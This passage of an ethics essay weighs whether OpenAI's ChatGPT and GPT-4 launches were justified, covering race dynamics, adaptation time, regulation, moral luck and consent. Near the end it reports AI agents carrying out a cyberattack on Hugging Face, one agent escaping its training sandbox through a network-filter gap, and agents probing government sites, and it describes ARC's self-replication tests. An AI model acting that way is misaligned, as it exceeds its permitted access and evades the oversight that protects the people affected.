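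OpenAI understood the danger better by the time of its later releases, but that does not necessarily make them worse overall. Google was already hurrying by March 2023, so GPT-4 may have added less to the race than ChatGPT did. But Altman wrote for OpenAI in December 2025 that the world took notice of ChatGPT, "and then much more when we launched GPT‑4", which suggests otherwise.

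## Did the expected benefits outweigh the risk?

OpenAI could have foreseen a race and still been right to launch ChatGPT, if the good it expected was large enough. Mangan's fourth condition requires a serious enough reason for allowing the harm. OpenAI's reason was that early release would give people more time to get used to AI, while its critics think the race left people with less.

### Counting the years

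Adaptation time is the date when dangerous AI arrives minus the date when society starts to take AI seriously. The dates in this table are invented. In each scenario, the launch brings serious attention forward from 2026 to 2023, but the amount it speeds up AI development varies.

| | Society takes AI seriously | Dangerous AI arrives | Adaptation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No launch** | 2026 | 2040 | 14 years |
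| **Launch speeds up AI by 2 years** | 2023 | 2038 | 15 years |
| **Launch speeds up AI by 3 years** | 2023 | 2037 | 14 years |
| **Launch speeds up AI by 6 years** | 2023 | 2034 | 11 years |

The launch gives people more time to adapt only if it brings their attention forward by more years than it brings the danger forward. A critic who shows only that AI will arrive sooner, or a supporter who shows only that people started paying attention sooner, has therefore proved just half the case.

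OpenAI could reply that people learn more in some years than in others. Alexander illustrated this with the 1970s, when anyone trying to make AI safe would have had only industrial robot arms to study and would have learned nothing useful. If companies would have kept capable models from the public until 2032 had there been no launch, then in the bottom row of the table people would have spent six years thinking about AI without using it and then eight years using it. With the launch, they get eleven years of using it. If a year with capable models is worth three without them, the launch gives people the equivalent of 33 years, compared with 30 if it hadn't happened. If it is worth only one and a half, the launch leaves people worse off, with the equivalent of 16½ years instead of 18.

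This is a good reply, but a year with capable models is more useful only if people can study them properly. For example, if a school has just rewritten its homework rules for one chatbot and another arrives before the end of term, the school learns little from the second.

The calculation also leaves out the other kind of acceleration, in which rivals cut their safety tests. They can do this without changing either date, and people would then spend the same number of years with less thoroughly tested systems.

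### What the attention produced

Surveys suggest that the American public did start to take AI more seriously in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023. The 2022 survey ran from 12 to 18 December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and the 2023 survey ran in July and August (Pew Research Center, 2026).

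ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause, but GPT-4 and two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI also came out in those months. These were partly reactions to ChatGPT's success or continuations of it, so OpenAI could claim some indirect credit for the public's response to them.

Later events fit OpenAI's argument less well. The company expected people to learn from each release, and the models of 2026 are far stronger than those of 2023. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Yet the share who are mainly concerned about AI was 52% again in June 2026 and had barely changed in between. Only adults under 30 grew much more worried, from 42% in 2023 to 55%. In a forecasting exercise described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, even people who follow AI closely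 overestimated how much the public would care about AI in 2025. Concern is also a poor measure of preparation, since people can worry for years about losing their jobs to AI without learning a new trade.

Governments did take some concrete steps. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, was originally meant mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. That approach didn't suit a chatbot with thousands of uses well. The final version, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

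ChatGPT's launch was not the only cause of those rules. EU governments had been discussing general-purpose AI since 2021, and they adopted a joint position that covered it on 6 December 2022, only six days after the launch, so they could hardly have written it in response. But that position left most of the detail for later, and the European Parliament added much more specific duties the following spring, when ChatGPT was in the news every day. The launch probably made the rules stricter and harder to drop.

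The launch did more to bring about the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test such models. So many governments would probably not have sent ministers to discuss chatbots that only a few developers had used. In 2025, however, both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

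By late 2026 regulation was moving unevenly. In July the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Those duties come mostly from the 2021 proposal. ChatGPT had more influence on the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

The United States has moved more slowly, although most of the leading developers are there. In January 2023, Axios described the federal government as still almost entirely limited to voluntary recommendations. Congress had still not passed an AI law by October 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). On 29 September, AI executives signed an accord on voluntary standards at the White House. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann,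 2026) called the accord toothless because it is only "morally binding". Some states have gone further. California requires AI companies to publish a plan for reducing catastrophic risks and to report any loss of control over a model, and OpenAI endorsed that law in August.

ChatGPT's launch drew attention within months, but binding rules took years, if they came at all. This weakens the case for the benefit but doesn't defeat it, because governments might have done even less if ChatGPT had arrived later.

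### Did the launch bring powerful AI closer?

After the launch, researchers expected AI to outperform human workers much sooner. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061. The date was 2060 in a survey that closed in August 2022, but by October 2023 it was 2047, thirteen years earlier.

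The launch may have shown researchers how close powerful AI already was, rather than bringing it thirteen years closer. People also revise a forecast when they learn something about a world that has not changed. If a hiker thinks the next village is ten miles away and then sees from a hilltop that it is only four, her estimate drops by six miles even though she has not walked that far. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the same month the earlier survey closed, so ChatGPT's success did not help create the model that probably surprised researchers most in 2023.

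The forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had to name the year by which machines would have an even chance of outdoing humans put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who had to give probabilities for particular years implied 34 years. That gap is larger than the shift between the two surveys. Researchers in both surveys also estimated dates for 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Those dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

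Forecasts made since those surveys mostly give earlier dates. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Participants in the AI Futures Project's exercise gave a median of 2030 for human-level AI, although Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, apparently about the same group, says they expected it by 2040. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates in expert surveys, but the oldest survey it cites gave a date of about 2050 and the next one gave a later date, 2061.

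Powerful AI seems closer than most experts thought in 2022, but we can't tell from the forecasts how much of the difference is due to ChatGPT. Investment is a better guide, because it can make powerful AI arrive sooner. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, reported data-centre revenue of $4.3 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2023 and $10.3 billion for the next. By then nearly every large technology company had decided it needed a chatbot or something like one, mainly because of ChatGPT.

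Still, other companies would have attracted money eventually. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies. That rivalry is older than ChatGPT, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, but it had much less money behind it before the launch. A reasonable guess is that the launch brought powerful AI forward by somewhere between a few months and a few years. That range includes the rows of the table in which people gain time as well as those in which they don't.

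### Did rivals become less careful?

Two weeks before the ChatGPT launch, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific research. Axios recounts that scholars complained it produced unreliable information, and Meta withdrew it after three days. Google, by contrast, opened Bard to the public just six weeks after the factual error in Bard's promotional video. The companies and products differ, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it illustrates how quickly waiting had come to seem worse than releasing a product that made errors.

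Google's proposed "green lane" is stronger evidence, because the company was looking for ways to respond to ChatGPT at the time. But a faster review is not always worse, since companies sometimes spend months on a review that two careful people could finish in a week. We also cannot know from the proposal alone which dangers Google missed.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some early users. Alexander suspected that Microsoft had received a rough version of GPT-4 and skipped safety steps that OpenAI would have taken, though he called this "total guesswork". If he was right, the harm is easy to trace to OpenAI, which supplied the model.

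In the week of the GPT-4 release, Altman told ABC News that some other developers would leave out safety limits that OpenAI used, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other AI developers* (2023). He meant this as a warning about those developers, but it was also a reason for OpenAI to be careful about what it encouraged them to copy.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine some of its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. By then OpenAI was competing with Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, so it is hard to blame the shorter tests on a product launch in 2022. The link between the launch and lower standards is strong for the first few months of 2023 and weakens with each new competitor.

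Anyone who discounts the harm in this way has to discount the benefit as well. If Google would have released a chatbot a few months later anyway, as Pichai has suggested, then the launch brought the race forward by only a few months, and OpenAI can take credit only for bringing public attention to AI, and perhaps the Bletchley summit, forward by the same amount.

United Nations University's *The Great AI Release* argues that nobody could have kept these tools from the public, because openly available models such as Meta's LLaMA and those of the French company Mistral would have spread them anyway. That may be true, but Meta released LLaMA three months after ChatGPT and Mistral did not exist until spring 2023, so these examples are better evidence of what happened after ChatGPT's launch than of what would have happened without it.

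### A reasonable risk or a lucky one?

OpenAI had none of this evidence in November 2022. It would be wrong to condemn the launch because of a race, or to excuse it because of a summit, that nobody could have predicted.

Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, which arises when we judge people partly by things they could not control. In a case adapted from Thomas Nagel, two lorry drivers neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one of them, and he cannot stop in time. The other drives home without incident. Most of us blame the first driver much more, although they were equally careless and only the child's movements made the difference. Nagel thought this reaction conflicts with the equally natural idea that people are to blame only for what they can control, and that both are hard to give up.

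However we settle that puzzle about blame, we have to judge proportionality by the benefits and risks that could be expected when the decision was made. The driver needed a good enough reason to set out with those brakes, and his reason was the same whether or not he met a child. If AI turns out well because of an unexpected breakthrough in safety research, that will not show that OpenAI took a reasonable risk. Kurt Cobb makes a similar point in Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026). He compares people who defend dangerous technologies by pointing out that humanity is still here to a man who has smoked for forty years and never had cancer.

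Most of OpenAI's staff thought few people would notice ChatGPT, so both the expected harm and the expected benefit were small. A chatbot that nobody uses would not start a race or get governments' attention.

Suppose ChatGPT had a one in twenty chance of becoming a sensation. That low probability reduces the expected benefit of more public attention to AI and the expected harm of a faster race by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is larger. OpenAI still needed a reason to think a sensation would do more good than harm. Its reason was its belief that people learn from using AI, but it had almost no evidence about whether the effect on attention would be larger than the effect on speed. Four years later, it is still unclear which was larger.

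In the other nineteen cases, ChatGPT would have attracted a modest number of users who reported its mistakes, and nobody else would have cared. Those reports were a small but very likely benefit, and probably the best reason OpenAI had for the launch as things looked at the time. They would be enough to justify it if the worst possible outcome were brief embarrassment for the company.

But many researchers think the worst case could be far worse than that. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas 2014) treats the seriousness of a risk of misuse as depending on both how likely the misuse is and how bad it would be. By that standard, even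 a small chance of a dangerous race could outweigh many useful bug reports.

Douglas also argues against the idea that scientists may spread knowledge without first assessing how people are likely to use it. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, as saying that when you see something "technically sweet" you do it first and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Douglas thinks we would not accept this from an arms manufacturer choosing its customers, and that scientists need a good argument to be an exception. He is writing about scientific knowledge, but the release of ChatGPT also spread knowledge, since every competitor learned from it what the public wanted.

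There is no public sign that OpenAI compared the attention ChatGPT might attract with the race it might provoke. If it made no such comparison, the release could still have been proportionate, but OpenAI would have been right partly by luck.

The balance was different for GPT-4 in March 2023. ChatGPT had already won the public's attention, so another release had less to gain, and OpenAI could see that Google was hurrying. GPT-4 could still teach people what a stronger model was like, but OpenAI now needed a better reason to release a model than it had needed in November. It also had far more information to help it find one.

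### People who never agreed

OpenAI's launch put at risk people who had never heard of the company, so good odds may not have been enough to justify it. Similarly, if a man bets his neighbour's savings without asking, the neighbour has a complaint even if the odds were excellent and the bet wins.

Altman addressed a broader version of this question on Politico's *Decoded* podcast in October 2026. Asked how OpenAI's view of regulation differed from Anthropic's, he replied that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's "agency". He said he would not trade those benefits for a world with no major hacks and no scams, because he thought people would do far more good than harm with AI.

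Tangermann responded to the remark by accusing Altman of being willing to sacrifice humanity. Cobb argued that no benefit can justify even the smallest chance of destroying civilisation, and noted that Altman himself had said AI might do this. A month earlier, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic had accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

Altman's position was more careful than the headlines suggested. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as telling people to accept "bounded risks" that "we understand", but not "the really catastrophic risk". According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026), which reproduces part of Politico's article, he counted a serious loss of control to AI as catastrophic. So he and Cobb agree in principle that people should not accept catastrophic risks, though they surely disagree about which activities create them.

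Cobb's rule forbids any choice that carries some chance of catastrophe, which makes it too strict to help us judge the launch. Keeping ChatGPT private also carried some chance of catastrophe, because people might have prepared too late, so the rule forbids both options. Cobb would have a stronger case against taking the risk repeatedly. Suppose each new release carried an independent one percent chance of disaster. One release might seem worth it, but the chance of at least one disaster in fifty releases would be about 39%. A policy of releasing successively stronger models therefore has to be judged by the whole series of releases.

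Altman's distinction also counts against the launch. ChatGPT's faults were mostly bounded, since a false answer can mislead a user but a later release can correct the fault. The race was neither bounded nor well understood, and OpenAI had already warned of such a race in its charter. In November 2026, Altman himself was warning that the race to build more powerful models needed greater caution (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). His rule would therefore give little support to starting a race by releasing a flawed chatbot, even though it would permit the chatbot's flaws.

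We allow people to put others at risk without asking them. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also drive or take buses, so they benefit from driving too. Drivers also carry insurance, and elected governments set the speed limits and can lower them. An AI race has few of these features. A farmer who never uses a chatbot shares the danger of a catastrophe but may get little of the benefit. No insurer could compensate the victims of the worst outcomes, and in November 2022 no government had decided how fast AI companies should move.

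OpenAI could argue that holding AI back would also have made a decision for people without asking them. Altman made this argument against the idea that one laboratory should keep a powerful technology and hand out its benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He has a point, because a patient who might have gained from AI never agreed to wait for it. (His criticism may not fit Anthropic, the company he was criticizing. In *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replies that the company's proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models.) Still, we usually need a stronger reason to expose people to a new danger than to make them wait for a new benefit. For example, a drug company doesn't need every patient's permission to delay a medicine until its trials are finished.

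The popularity of chatbots also doesn't show that people have agreed to the race. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write a cover letter has accepted that the letter may contain mistakes, but not that Google should shorten its safety reviews, and she couldn't stop Google from doing so by closing her account.

In August 2026 Altman said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). That year, majorities of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. An opinion poll is not a vote, and people might answer differently if a slower pace meant giving something up. But if OpenAI's right to take risks on the public's behalf comes from the public, the poll result weakens its claim to that right.

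## What OpenAI did, and could have done, to limit the race

A company that imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it should at least keep that risk as small as it reasonably can. Walzer held bomber crews to the same standard. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI took any step in November 2022 to avoid provoking its rivals, which is unsurprising if it expected so little of ChatGPT. By the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had studied the risk of provoking them and asked outsiders how to reduce it.

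### What the forecasters predicted

OpenAI described this work in GPT-4's system card, the part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that covers the model's dangers and what the company did to reduce them. A short passage discusses what OpenAI called "acceleration risk", the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and make powerful AI arrive sooner. The term therefore covers both kinds of acceleration. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch.

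OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their track records in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changes to GPT-4's timing, publicity and method of sale would affect measurable signs of acceleration. Among other things, they predicted less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months, or if it publicised GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity, especially when a model offers new abilities that anyone can use. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had introduced as only a research preview.

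OpenAI separately studied how GPT-4 might affect relations between countries. It concluded that the most likely effect was more demand for competing products abroad. It also listed government innovation policies and the exchange of know-how between scientists among the factors that could speed up AI development. It called its forecasting methods experimental.

OpenAI did not wait the further six months, which would have delayed GPT-4 until September. It released the model on 14 March, about two months later than Altman had originally planned. Members of the public had access to GPT-4 before the six months of safety work ended, because Microsoft had been running it in its Bing preview for five weeks before the launch. OpenAI was still testing the launch version on 10 March. It did not keep the launch quiet either, and Altman gave ABC News an interview that week, though a quiet launch was probably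 impossible after ChatGPT. OpenAI did at first limit access to paying subscribers and developers on a waiting list, but a shortage of chips may explain that as well as caution does.

OpenAI explained why quiet publicity might not work, but not why it rejected the delay. It may have feared that competitors would use the time to catch up, and Anthropic did release its chatbot Claude on the same day as GPT-4. No rival clearly matched GPT-4 for about a year, so OpenAI could probably have waited and kept its lead, though it could not have known that in March.

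The forecast is also less informative than it seems. OpenAI did not publish which signs of acceleration it asked about or how large the predicted effect was, and a six-month delay would hardly have been worthwhile if it slowed the race by only a week. OpenAI also did not report asking what society would lose by getting GPT-4 later.

Blaming OpenAI more than a company that never consulted anyone would be perverse, because it would teach companies not to ask. But OpenAI had identified a precaution that would probably have helped, so it needs to justify declining it in a way that a company unaware of the precaution could not, and it has never published its reason.

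### Other ways to prepare people

OpenAI could have prepared the public and governments in several less provocative ways, alone or together.

OpenAI could have spent the autumn of 2022 showing the newly trained GPT-4 privately to ministers, regulators and education officials, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. They would have learned more from GPT-4 than from the weaker ChatGPT. But private briefings wouldn't have reached the teachers who mark students' essays, or led voters to ask ministers what the government would do about AI. Briefings might also have started a race between governments, since one that saw a powerful model early might have decided to pay for its own. They would have been a useful addition to a public release, but a poor substitute for one if people really do learn about AI by using it.

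Limited access would have preserved more of the benefit. OpenAI had released an earlier model, GPT-2, in stages over nine months in 2019 and kept a waiting list for Dall-E 2 until September 2022. It could have capped ChatGPT at 100,000 users and reserved some places for teachers, civil servants and researchers. If each user had asked ten questions, OpenAI would have had a million answers to learn from, and journalists would have had plenty to report.

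The highest guess in the staff betting pool was also 100,000 users, so by the company's own expectations such a cap would have turned nobody away. It would, however, have prevented the rush of users that alarmed Google. OpenAI could have set a cap without predicting ChatGPT's success, so the missing cap is a more serious criticism of the November launch than the failure to predict that success.

A cap on users might not have worked for long. Waiting lists can make a product more desirable, users would have posted their favourite answers online, and Google's engineers could have judged the chatbot from a few hundred of them. Still, Google would have seen an impressive demonstration rather than a product that gained a million users in five days, so its executives would have had less reason to think search was in immediate danger.

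After December, OpenAI could have left the free preview online and waited to build a business on it. Instead, it soon sold a paid version, let Microsoft use GPT-4 in Bing, and offered ChatGPT's underlying model to other software companies. OpenAI would have lost revenue by waiting. The public would still have learned almost as much about the technology, because a teacher learns as much from a free chatbot as from one inside Bing. Waiting would also have spared Google the most direct threat to its main business. However, OpenAI may not have been free to refuse Microsoft, because it depended on Microsoft's money and computing power, and a free service with millions of users is expensive to run.

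An agreement with rivals would have been easiest before the launch. Google and Meta were already holding back their best chatbots in 2022, so a promise to test for some minimum period, or to warn each other before a major release, would have required little of them. Small companies such as Stability AI had less to lose and might have refused. Competition law was also an obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to keep products off the market.

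OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Its members later agreed to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes that agreement as narrow and its use as unclear. None of the agreement's categories concerns how quickly companies release models.

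The most ambitious proposal came from outside the industry, in an open letter published a week after the GPT-4 release. It asked all laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, although Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5.

### Anthropic holds back Claude

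Anthropic had a working version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company wanted to avoid setting off an arms race and lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Anthropic shared OpenAI's sense of urgency but drew a different conclusion about releasing chatbots. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that AI might begin to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution within a decade.

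*Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, examines how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI, and uses Claude as an example. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published it in October 2023. Anyone can promise to be careful, so a promise alone proves little. A *costly signal* is a statement or action that makes the sender lose money, reputation or political standing if it breaks its word. The table sets the paper's four kinds of cost beside examples from the chatbot race.

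| Kind of cost | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | The sender makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. | OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. |
| **Sunk costs** | The sender accepts the cost from the start. | OpenAI spends months testing GPT-4 before selling it. |
| **Installment costs** | The sender goes on paying in the future. | Anthropic gives up revenue for as long as it keeps Claude private. |
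| **Reducible costs** | The sender pays up front but may recover some of the money later. | A company pays for research that makes its models easier to understand, and customers later prefer them. |

The three authors thought Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused. They gave OpenAI some credit for the GPT-4 system card but thought the ChatGPT launch had overshadowed it. Competitors were already hurrying by then, and the system card's frank discussion of racing did little to persuade anyone that OpenAI would not race. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) helps explain this, because it treats a signal's meaning as depending on how a community uses it, not just on its words. Rivals that see a company warn about races and then release two major products in four months will prepare for another release.

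Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper appeared, so she knew the company well but was not a neutral observer. Altman objected to the paper, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker report that he tried to have her removed from the board. He reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. The board dismissed him the month after the paper came out, and Toner lost her seat when he returned.

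Costly signals and Walzer's duty of due care both involve sacrifice, but a signal works only if others notice it. The French pilots who flew low protected civilians whether or not anybody noticed. Few outsiders knew about Anthropic's decision in 2022, so Anthropic may have taken due care while sending almost no signal to other companies. Some observers have even guessed, on thin evidence, that OpenAI built ChatGPT partly because its staff had heard how good Claude was.

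Anthropic's restraint did not last, either. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only second-best models. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, and according to the post it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. This is a critic's account of private conversations, but the releases are public, and Anthropic now competes with OpenAI for the strongest model.

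### Can one company slow a race?

OpenAI's defenders could reply that restraint by one company changes little, and Anthropic's experience supports this. Anthropic kept Claude private, and the race started anyway. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private too, somebody else might have launched a chatbot in 2023, in which case OpenAI's restraint would have delayed the race by a few months.

Anthropic's restraint failed because OpenAI didn't join in. OpenAI can't cite that failure as its reason for abandoning caution, because its own release caused it. OpenAI was also unusually well placed to slow the race, because Google and Meta were still waiting.

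Limited experimental evidence suggests that the leader's behaviour matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simplified race were more inclined to develop unsafely when they had fallen behind. If companies behave the same way, a leader that advertises its lead gives the others a reason to cut corners, and delaying a release weakens that reason. The finding came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered, and the game was short. The game also focused on the risk to the players themselves, whereas an AI company that cuts corners endangers other people too, which may make the temptation greater.

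Walzer did not ask crews to accept risks that would make the mission fail. OpenAI could similarly argue that falling behind would have ended its influence over AI safety. That would be a good defence against a demand to stop for years, but it is a much less convincing reason for refusing to cap a research preview or for releasing GPT-4 in March instead of September.

### The promised audits and reassessment

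In his February 2023 statement, Altman went further than the charter by writing that efforts like OpenAI's should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. He said the company would discuss this in more detail later that year. In July, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that independent experts would take part in testing their models before release.

Outsiders have tested many of OpenAI's models, but not always the finished version, which an audit would normally examine. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studied whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and computing power without human help. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this. OpenAI did not let ARC train the model further for the task, as someone determined to misuse it might, or test the final version,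 which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to do both before anyone could judge the danger reliably.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* quotes ARC as calling its own testing "insufficient for many reasons". Another outside tester, Aviv Ovadya, concluded that red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, was not enough by itself. The six-month delay that the forecasters considered would have given ARC time to do the missing experiments, so it might have reduced the danger from inadequate testing as well as the danger from a faster race.

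Similar complaints followed later releases. In December 2024, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the safety results OpenAI published with its o1 model did not come from the version it had released, though he thought METR, the evaluation group that grew out of ARC, had probably tested the final model. By 2025, some testers also had far less time. Outside evaluators have since gained closer access, but they still have to agree on the terms with OpenAI. OpenAI has kept its promise if that means having independent experts look at its models, but not if it means requiring a model to pass an audit before anyone can use it.

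OpenAI had also promised to change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. For more than three years it published no general reassessment of that balance. It had a good occasion to do so in May 2024, when Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman answered that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that practical experience would help, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Their reply defended the policy of learning from releases but did not reassess whether its benefits still outweighed its risks.

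### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI changed its plans in 2026 after its AI agents carried out a cyberattack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It paused some training, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported in August. In mid-September, Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could monitor and control it.

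Five days after that interview appeared, another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was training it. It used a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot on the internet. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within fifteen minutes, and the company considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. But Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

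On 25 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). ChatGPT and the models that OpenAI sells to other companies stayed online.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to reconsider how it deployed models, but in 2026 it paused their development. Pausing development may do more to slow the arrival of powerful AI than changing deployment, because a company that has finished an expensive model is under great pressure to sell it. But OpenAI paused to fix its security, and any slowing of the race was a side effect.

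Constantin reported that OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though OpenAI gave no figure. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks laboratories make their money in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so every week of delay shortens that period. If he is right, even a short pause is the kind of sacrifice Walzer had in mind.

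On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that every leading laboratory accept limits on AI capability, which would share the sacrifice among them. It suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would make an agreement easier to check, but two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in how dangerous they are, for example because one has better safeguards or tools. OpenAI has not named the first limit, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have to delay its own next model.

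Anthropic announced a delay of its own that day without waiting for an agreement. It put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei stressing that no incident had forced the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up almost half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than a hundred employees were also moving to safety work.

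Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced the delay in the second part of an essay whose first part, published in September, had called for slower AI development. Landymore reported that Anthropic's new rules require it to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, although Amodei had previously called for 60. Evidently, even a company that believes in waiting finds it hard to wait alone for long. The six-month delay that OpenAI declined in 2023 would have been more than four times as long as Anthropic's training delay, but OpenAI's lead was probably larger then than any laboratory's is now.

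### Does later care change earlier blame?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 made it more careful, but they don't change how careful it was with its launches in 2022 and 2023.

They might make OpenAI look worse by suggesting that it should have paused all along. American courts limit a similar inference. If a landlord fixes a stair after a tenant falls on it, the tenant can't use the repair to prove that the landlord was negligent, partly because landlords might otherwise leave their stairs broken. But if the landlord claims that the stair couldn't have been fixed, the tenant can use the repair to show that it could.

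Both halves of the rule are useful here. The dangers were much clearer in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so by stopping then, OpenAI did not admit that continuing in 2023 had been reckless. But the pauses weaken the claim that a company in a race cannot realistically stop. OpenAI stopped twice in three months, even though it had more competitors close behind it than when it released GPT-4.

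OpenAI's later conduct also matters because the race is still going on. On Uniacke's account, someone who has given others the opportunity to do harm has a stronger duty than a stranger to prevent it. A camper whose fire spreads into the forest ought to stay and fight it, and walking away would be a further wrong. If OpenAI helped start the race, it has begun to meet this duty by pausing and asking for shared limits. If the limits work, there may be less harm to blame anyone for, but they won't change how careful or careless OpenAI was when it released early.

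## Was the protective intention sincere?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that it will now give something up for safety, but they don't show why it released ChatGPT in 2022. The discussion so far has assumed that the plan OpenAI described in public was its real one. If it wasn't, OpenAI can hardly cite that plan as a reason to blame it less.

### What the defence needs

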